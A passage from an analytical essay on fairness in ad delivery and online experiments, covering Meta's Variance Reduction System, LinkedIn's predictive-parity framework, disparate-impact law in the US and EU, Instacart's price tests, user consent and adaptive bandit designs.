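The housing department's complaint became a Justice Department lawsuit, which alleged that Meta's algorithms for delivering housing ads relied partly on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects. Imana and colleagues, including Korolova, who also worked on the 2019 audit, say that the audit served as a starting point for the lawsuit. A court approved a settlement on June 27, 2022, six days after the government filed the case. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

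VRS changes the bids for an ad while it is running:

1. It looks at everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and calculates each group's share of all the ad impressions these people received in the past 30 days. This is the eligible ratio.
2. It calculates each group's share of the new ad's impressions, the delivery ratio.
3. It measures the distance between the two.
4. It raises or lowers the bids for particular users to reduce that distance.

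The settlement calls this distance the variance, although it is not a variance in the statistical sense:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. This means 10% of impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratios. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta must keep the variance for gender to 10% or less in 91.7% of ads, and the variance for inferred race to 10% or less in 81%.

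In their evaluation of VRS, Imana and colleagues point out two ways Meta could meet these targets without helping many people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance is zero. The targets also count large and small ads equally. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions, so Meta could in principle exempt most impressions and still meet the target for race. The researchers do not show that Meta has done either. Meta gives the outside reviewer, Guidehouse, the impressions and variance of each housing ad, so Guidehouse could check whether large ads miss the limit more often, as the researchers recommend. It could not detect repeated showings to the same people, because these data do not count individuals.

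### What VRS changes, and what it costs

Imana and colleagues tested VRS by running each of six ads twice, once with a housing label, which activates the system, and once without. The ads included ones for a hair product, golf and colleges. None was for housing, because Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads. Each ad had a budget of $20, and the two copies went to separate audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other. The researchers repeated this with three sets of audiences and measured race and gender separately, which gave 36 comparisons.

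The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without VRS, but with VRS it was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender had less room to improve because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without VRS.

These figures probably flatter VRS somewhat. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that used VRS. An ad with VRS will naturally be closer to that average. But the changes in the audience for the hair-product ad, which the researchers had expected to skew towards Black women, do not depend on this estimate:

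| Label on the hair-product ad | Black users' share |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads in 2023, but in this test it had much less effect on ads with those labels than on ads labeled as housing. The settlement's numerical targets apply only to housing.

The housing label also made ads less efficient. On average, an ad with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it, so part of the greater equality came from levelling down. The researchers tested only small campaigns, and the effects might differ for larger ones.

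They also tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, but the result suggests that reducing the disparity can cost less than it does under VRS.

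Corpus and Koenecke used budget splitting in a US state agency's Google campaign, which advertised support for small businesses. The agency's ads had consistently reached more users whom Google labelled male. Google cannot assign a gender to some users and does not let advertisers target those users directly, so separate campaigns for men and women would leave them out. Corpus and Koenecke designed a split that included these users. It reduced the skew and cost less than more detailed targeting by gender. US advertisers cannot target housing, job or credit ads by gender, so the platform itself would have to split the budget for those ads.

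*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) proposes asking users which ads for economic opportunities they want, instead of relying on the platform's judgement of relevance. This would help people whose past clicks are a poor guide to the jobs or courses they would consider. It would not remove the effect of competition, because some users would still cost more to reach than others.

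### Court cases and rulings since 2025

The settlement does not cover ads for colleges. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organization, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., over the pattern the education audit had measured. The Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, which gives the plaintiff's side, describes the group's allegation that Meta steers for-profit college ads towards Black users and public college ads towards white users. On July 24, 2025, the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* allowed the case to proceed without deciding whether the allegations are true.

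Two European equality bodies have ruled against Meta over job ads. Dotto reported for CNN that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on February 18, 2025 that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes by showing ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it. The evidence included test ads by the non-profit Global Witness. According to the Dutch law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, the institute accepted that this research established a presumption of indirect discrimination. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) describes a similar decision in France that October.

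The US Justice Department announced in January 2023 that a court would oversee Meta's compliance with the housing settlement through June 27, 2026. The department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists Guidehouse's reports only up to December 2024. One pair of ads in the external evaluation cost $40, and outsiders can repeat the experiment to see whether the housing label still changes who sees an ad now that the agreed oversight period has passed.

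## When an unequal effect is unfair

Anyone who concludes from the job site's test that the new ranking is biased against women is relying on five premises:

1. The difference between the effects on women and on men is real.
2. A higher application rate is good for members.
3. Women are a group whose treatment matters morally or legally.
4. The difference doesn't come from preferences that the site should respect.
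5. The site has no sufficient justification for the difference, or it had a less harmful way to achieve the same aim.

The test supports only the claim that the difference is real. An interaction 6.7 standard errors from zero, in a randomized comparison, is very good evidence of that. Testing ten times as many users would make the estimate more precise but add no support for the other four claims, because those concern what is good for people and what the site owes them. Other data, such as a survey or a test of a different version, can help with some of these questions.

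### When more of a metric is not a benefit

Suppose a social network sends extra notifications, and daily use rises by 6 minutes among people under 25 and by 1 minute among everyone else, an interaction of 5 minutes. The change favours the younger users if use is a benefit, but if most of them would rather spend less time on the site, the same interaction means that the change harms them.

The network could look for evidence by giving a random half of each age group an easy way to switch the notifications off. If 40% of the younger users and 10% of the older ones did so, it would be hard to argue that the younger users had gained more. The evidence would still be incomplete, because some people who want to use the site less never change a setting, and others say they want to cut down but enjoy the time they spend there. Someone has to decide whether to believe what people say or what they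 do, and that is a judgement about well-being that can't be made from the usage figures.

Outcomes that sound more plainly beneficial have the same problem. Picard (2023), in *Does Personalized Allocation Make Our Experimental Designs More Fair?*, points out that returning to work may be desirable only if the new job is stable. An equal effect on a metric can also benefit one group more than another. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that visibility can bring harassment, so an extra 100 profile views on LinkedIn might be a clear gain for a man but a mixed one for a woman.

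### Which groups and which preferences count

A large enough test will find unequal effects between almost any two sets of people, including phone and computer users. Most of these differences are engineering problems, but a difference may be unfair when it affects a legally protected group. Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. A group can also matter morally without being legally protected, and the long-term unemployed are an obvious candidate on a job site. A technical category can also stand in for a social one, as when the people with the oldest phones are mostly poor.

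An unequal effect is harder to judge when it comes from users' preferences. The causal tree traced the job site's unequal effect to members who look for work only near home, as three-quarters of the women do. The new ranking favours distant vacancies, so it harmed these women by ignoring their preference, and the site can't excuse the effect by saying that women prefer nearby jobs. If a site instead added many night shifts to its listings, men's applications might rise while women's stayed the same, because fewer women want to work at night. That preference would be a reasonable defence, since women could still see the same vacancies as before and would have lost nothing.

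Users' preferences are a weaker defence of an unequal effect when those preferences have an unfair origin. Some women may search near home because they do most of the childcare, and some may skip senior vacancies because they expect a rejection. A ranking that learns from clicks will then stop showing them senior vacancies. The site could show a random sample of women these vacancies with evidence that the employers have hired people with similar backgrounds. If applications rose, the earlier lack of interest came partly from how the women expected employers to treat them. If applications didn't rise, the site would still have to decide how far to defer to a preference formed under unequal conditions, and I don't think any experiment could settle that.

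An unequal effect can also come from other people's preferences. If recruiters click more often on men's profiles, a ranking that puts men first gives recruiters what they want, but few people would accept that as an excuse for ranking women lower.

### Justifications and alternatives

The job site can defend the new ranking on the grounds that it produces more applicants in total. People will disagree about whether that increase makes up for the women's loss.

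They might not need to have that argument. Suppose the site used the new ranking only for members who search widely and kept the old one for those who search near home. The tree put the effects of the new ranking at about +2.2 points for the wider searchers and −1.8 for the local ones. If those estimates are right, the mixed version would do this:

| Version | Men | Women | All members |
|---|---|---|---|
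| New ranking for everyone | +1.2 points | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| New ranking for wider searchers only | +1.65 | +0.55 | +1.2 |

Both groups do better under the mixed version, so the site can no longer use the total to defend the original launch. The mixed version would satisfy someone who objects to harm, but the interaction is still 1.1 points in men's favour, so it would not satisfy someone who objects to a widening gap.

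The site would have to run another test to confirm these figures. Experiments can therefore provide evidence about alternatives, but only those that somebody has built. Statistics cannot determine whether a justification is sufficient.

### Why "no unequal effect" does not mean "fair"

A company is more likely to want to argue the converse, that its algorithm is fair because the test found no unequal effect. Two familiar problems with this argument are that both versions may share a flaw and that the sample may be too small to detect the harm. Even if neither problem applies, and a very large test has shown that the site's change had the same effect on men and women, it doesn't follow that the algorithm is fair.

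A product can be unfair even if the interaction, the difference in its effect between groups, is zero. It may be equally unfair to everyone, as when a job site ranks paid vacancies above better ones and everyone's chances fall by 2 points. Opposite effects within a group can also cancel out in the average. A change might help women looking for nursing jobs and hurt women looking for engineering jobs, and the nurses' gain doesn't help the engineers.

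A process can also have an unequal step even when its overall results are equal. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates for promotion sued after failing a required exam. The employer replied that it had promoted 13.5% of the white candidates and a larger share of the Black ones. According to FindLaw's summary, the US Supreme Court held that this "bottom line" did not prevent the plaintiffs from making a case about the exam. An A/B test on a final outcome such as hires measures only the bottom line, so a company that wants to rule out an unequal step has to compare the groups at each stage.

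### LinkedIn's split between equal treatment and equity

LinkedIn's 2023 framework is an attempt to decide who inside a company should answer these questions. Jain and colleagues summarize it as an equation:

AI fairness = equal AI treatment + product equity.

Engineers are responsible for making sure the algorithm treats people equally. Equity covers what people get from the product as a whole, and is the responsibility of a wider group that can change goals, policies and design.

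Equal treatment has a precise definition when the algorithm allocates something scarce, such as places in a list of recommended people. A given score should then predict the same result for every group:

P(Y = 1 | score = s, group = a) is the same for every group a,

where Y = 1 might mean that a recommendation leads to a connection. This is called predictive parity. Suppose that among profiles with a score of 0.10, 10% of the men's and 12% of the women's lead to a connection. The model underrates the women, and equal treatment means raising their scores to 0.12. For people who receive recommendations, where nothing scarce is at stake, LinkedIn instead checks whether the service meets a minimum standard for each group.

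The case study concerns "People Also Viewed", a box that suggests further profiles to someone who is reading one. The model underrated women. LinkedIn's rule is to try remedies that don't use demographic data before any that do, and the engineers tested both kinds on past data:

| Change to the model | Remaining gap in predictive parity |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| Many more facts about members, but not gender | 13.1% |
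| Gender as an input | 2.8% |
| Separate adjustment of men's and women's scores | 0% |

They chose the separate adjustment. In the A/B test described earlier, which checked for unwanted contact, this adjustment also narrowed the gap and raised clicks and other actions on the suggested profiles by 2%.

The corrected model fails a blindness test, since changing the gender on a profile changes its score. Jain and colleagues call this an "apparent paradox" and reply that the scores now mean the same thing for men and women. I find that convincing under their definition of "equal treatment", which is equally accurate scores, but many members would take the phrase to mean that the software ignores their gender.

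The argument for judging outcomes instead is that the scores predict how members behave, and members may be prejudiced. In the field experiment with fictitious profiles, LinkedIn members accepted fewer connection requests from Black men than from white men. A model that learned this pattern perfectly would satisfy predictive parity, but it would give Black men lower scores and so pass on the members' prejudice. Groups that have rarely used the site are also at a disadvantage. The model has little evidence of their success, so it gives them scores near zero, never shows these people to other members, and gets no further evidence.

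Jain and colleagues concede that equal treatment of this kind can preserve the status quo and even harm under-represented groups. They propose adding measures outside the model. For example, recruiters can hide names and photos, and get a prompt when their results include few women. The product could also reserve perhaps 5% of sessions to show people whom the model may be underrating. In their hypothetical example, a list of 75 men and 25 women grows over time to 75 men and 40 women without anyone losing a place.

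There are decent reasons for keeping such measures out of the model. An engineer who tunes a ranking may know little about the history behind a gap, and an adjustment inside a model can outlast the conditions that justified it. The weakness of the split is that only predictive parity has a formula. LinkedIn's paper gives no comparable standard for equity and leaves the details of that strategy to later work, so a company could achieve parity and neglect equity indefinitely. Subgroup experiments are most useful for equity, because they measure what happened to people rather than how accurate the scores were.

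### How US law would use a test result

US law has a version of the five-premise argument in the doctrine of disparate impact, which can make a neutral practice illegal because of its unequal effects. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is hostile to the doctrine, sets out the three steps of a claim:

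| Step | Who has to show it | What an A/B test could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparate impact | The person complaining | Strong evidence that one change caused a difference |
| The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The employer | The overall gain, if the metric reflects the needs of the job |
| The employer refuses an equally effective practice with less impact | The person complaining | A direct comparison with the alternative |

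Plaintiffs often lose because they must identify a specific practice, and they can usually see only that a workforce is unbalanced. Randomization solves that problem for the change being tested, but not for a gap that existed before the test. An experiment could also become evidence against the company that ran it. If an employer tests two screening algorithms that find equally good staff and launches the one that rejects more women, its own records provide most of the evidence needed for the third step. Title VII applies to employers and employment agencies, so it fits a screening tool better than a social feed.

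The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. President Trump ordered agencies to abandon the doctrine in April 2025. The opinion of June 9, 2026 concluded that the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which contain the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. It would let employers justify a practice by showing only that it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

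But the statute has not changed. The law firm Epstein Becker Green stresses that the opinion binds only the EEOC, that employees can still sue in federal court, and that many states enforce similar laws. New York and New Jersey expanded theirs in December 2025. In housing, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015. The lawyers de Kervor and Levine say it has never ruled on them in lending. The federal lending rule is now in dispute. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a suit filed on October 29 against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for dropping the doctrine from its credit regulation. Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

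Companies also face a newer risk because federal agencies now request the same statistics to look for intentional discrimination, according to the National Law Review. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral step counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A company that changes a ranking because it harmed Black users could therefore have to defend the change. The job site's mixed version would be easier to defend, since its stated purpose is to show people vacancies in the area where they search.

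### What EU law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to look for such problems themselves. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including LinkedIn. They must assess the risks that their services and algorithms pose to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, at least once a year and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact. They must then take reasonable measures against those risks, and independent auditors check their compliance.

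A subgroup result would be natural evidence in such an assessment. But the act doesn't require platforms to split their A/B tests by gender or race, or limit how unequal an effect may be. EU equality law is closer to the American three steps. It allows a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group only if the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. A test showing that a less harmful version works just as well would make it hard to argue that the means are necessary.

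### Instacart's price tests

In the cases so far, the version being tested may have been unfair. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, faced the complaint that the testing itself was unfair.

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a joint investigation with Consumer Reports and the media organization More Perfect Union, recruited 437 volunteers. In each of five sessions in September 2025, covering stores in four cities, volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from the same store to their Instacart carts at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. The researchers discarded incomplete or incorrect submissions, which left 193. About 74% of the items had more than one price. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and at most 23%. At a Safeway in Seattle, 8% of the shoppers saw a price of $3.99 for a box of crackers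 and 62% saw $4.89.

Instacart replied that these were ordinary A/B tests, which retailers use to learn how sensitive shoppers in general are to an item's price. It said it assigned customers at random, that some saw slightly higher prices than before the test and others slightly lower, and that neither it nor its retail partners used personal data to set prices.

The investigation's results are consistent with random assignment. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, and found no meaningful differences. With 193 volunteers, the study could rule out only fairly large differences. If basket totals had a standard deviation of 2.5%, it could reliably detect a difference of about 1% between two equal groups, but a group of 19 people would have had to pay about 1.7% more than the rest for the study to reliably detect it. The volunteers were also not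 representative of the country.

The most quoted figure, Groundwork Collaborative's estimate that the tests could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, is weaker. That is 7% of Instacart's estimate of such a household's annual grocery bill. The gap between the lowest and highest published totals ranged from 4.5% to 8.4% across the five stores, so the 7% appears to describe the whole gap. A family would lose $1,200 only if it got the highest prices all year, compared with a family that always got the lowest. Instacart is right to object to that, because temporary random assignments would tend to even out over a year, and the average customer might have paid no more than before.

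Instacart's other reassurances are less convincing. Its marketing had called the price changes "negligible" and said that they affected only a few of the products a person buys. But the volunteers fell into a few groups, four to seven at the stores for which the investigation gives a count, and everyone in a group saw the same set of prices. Someone who was shown a high price for cereal therefore tended to see high prices for much of the basket. Instacart also says that retailers control their prices, yet Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had been taking Target's public prices and testing how much to add.

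If Instacart's account is accurate, the charge of discrimination fails at the third premise, because the people who paid more were chosen at random. Many customers were still angry. People can object to paying $4.89 for something another customer gets for $3.99 without believing that the shop is biased against their race or gender. Random assignment is fair in that it gives everyone the same chance of a good price, but that is little comfort to those who are charged more. It also doesn't make the burden equal, since a 5% rise takes a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's. And if the participating shops were mostly in poorer districts, poorer people would have been in more tests.

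On December 22, 2025, Instacart ended the price tests. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* adds that retailers and brands may still test promotions and discounts on the platform. Instacart had told the investigators that brands may use behavioural data to decide on discounts, and when only some people get a discount, customers still pay different prices. In October 2026 the FTC ordered Instacart and eight other companies to explain how they set prices. This is a market study, not a finding that anyone broke the law, as James (2026) explains in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*.

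### Whether users have to agree

Instacart said on its website that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment", and the same is true of most A/B tests. The best-known dispute about this followed a Facebook study published in 2014 by Adam Kramer and colleagues. For a week, Facebook showed some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to see whether moods spread. The effects were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about 0.1% fewer positive words. Facebook relied on its terms of service for consent, and users had no way to decline.

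Defenders of such tests argue that since a company may change its feed or prices for everyone without asking, it seems odd to require permission to try the same change on 1% of people, especially when the alternative is to launch it untested. This argument works well for a new ranking that the company sincerely hopes is better, but less well when the company expects one version to be worse for the people who get it, as with a higher price or a gloomier feed. Customers can also see a price rise that applies to everyone and complain or go elsewhere, whereas a shopper in a random test has no way of knowing that others pay less.

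Asking each person for consent would damage many experiments. Shoppers who knew about a price test could switch accounts until they got the low price, and those who agreed to take part would not be typical. If members of a minority were more suspicious of experiments and declined more often, the platform would learn less about the group whose treatment it most needed to check. As a workable compromise, the platform could tell users in plain language that it runs tests, let them opt out of those that affect money or mood, and publish the results. For the riskiest tests, it could first describe the test to a sample of users and ask whether they would mind.

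### The burden on small groups

Testing whether a change harms a small group means exposing a larger share of that group to it. Suppose a platform has a million users, 50,000 of whom belong to a minority, and a test needs 15,000 people from the minority in each version. If the platform also puts 15,000 other users in each version, 30% of the minority gets the untested change, compared with 1.6% of everyone else, so a member of the minority is 19 times as likely to get it.

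Suppose the change lowers the minority's application rate by 1 point. During the test, 150 fewer members of the group apply. If the company had launched without testing, 500 fewer would have applied in that period and in every later period of the same length. The extra exposure is therefore worthwhile for the group, provided that the company acts on the result. If managers are going to launch regardless of the subgroup results, the minority has carried most of the risk for no benefit. A company that samples a group heavily should decide beforehand how large a loss would stop the launch.

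It also needs a rule for stopping the test. The rule should stop a test more readily for harm than for benefit, because continuing a harmful test injures people, while continuing a successful one only delays a benefit. The job site might check 20 groups once a week for four weeks and stop if any group's loss has a one-sided p-value below 0.001. With 80 checks, the chance of a false alarm is at most 8%. In a group with 4,000 members in each version and a baseline rate of 12%, an observed loss of about 2.2 percentage points would trigger the rule. Smaller losses would be assessed only in the final analysis.

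Stopping a test as soon as the overall result looks good, before the small groups have enough data, favors the majority. In medicine, a committee independent of the sponsor often decides when to stop a trial. A platform could at least give that decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch.

### Picard's argument about adaptive assignment

An ordinary A/B test keeps giving half of its participants the worse version even as evidence against it mounts. An adaptive experiment, also called a multi-armed bandit, assigns more new participants to whichever version has done better so far. A contextual bandit does this separately for different kinds of people. Picard asks whether that makes the experiment fairer to its participants.

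She says the answer depends on which kind of fairness one wants, and lists four: good outcomes for participants, a simple rule that they can understand in advance, an equal chance of treatment for people who differ only in a protected characteristic, and little use of personal data. An ordinary randomized trial is best for someone who cares only about the simple rule, while someone who cares only about outcomes would do best with a contextual bandit that uses all the data it has.

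Her simulation has four equally common types of people, defined by a protected characteristic, such as gender, and by another that an algorithm may acceptably use. The treatment helps two types and harms the other two. From the effects she assumes, one can calculate how much each group gains on average once each rule has settled down, compared with treating nobody:

| Who gets the treatment | Protected group | Other group | Everyone |
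|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | +0.75 | 0 | +0.38 |
| Everyone, because the average effect is positive | +1.5 | 0 | +0.75 |
| Whoever benefits, judging by the acceptable characteristic only | +2.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Whoever benefits, judging by both characteristics | +2.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |

Ignoring the protected characteristic leaves the other group worse off than if the experiment had never happened. Using it helps the other group without making the protected group worse off, but people who differ only in, say, gender then get different treatment. Picard also considers someone who wants a mixture of these goods, and none of the four designs she simulated gives that person the best balance.

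A bandit that optimizes only the average also risks giving everyone what suits the majority, which she describes as a breach of the principle of non-dictatorship. On the job site, it would move all the women to the new ranking because the overall effect is +0.4 points. A bandit that used gender would keep women on the old ranking and give men the new one. One that used search area would arrive at the mixed version described above, which does better for both men and women without using gender. This is possible only if the site has recorded the characteristic that matters.

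Small groups are at a disadvantage here too, since the algorithm needs data from each group to learn what works for it. It might also stop assigning a version after a few unlucky results. Picard suggests keeping every group's chance of getting each version above some minimum, such as 5%, so that evidence keeps coming in. But then a few people continue to get the version that looks worse, which adaptive assignment was supposed to end.

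Her case for adaptive designs also assumes that everyone wants more of the outcome. Because the extra notifications work well on people under 25, a bandit that maximized daily use would soon send them to nearly all the users in that group who were hoping to cut down.
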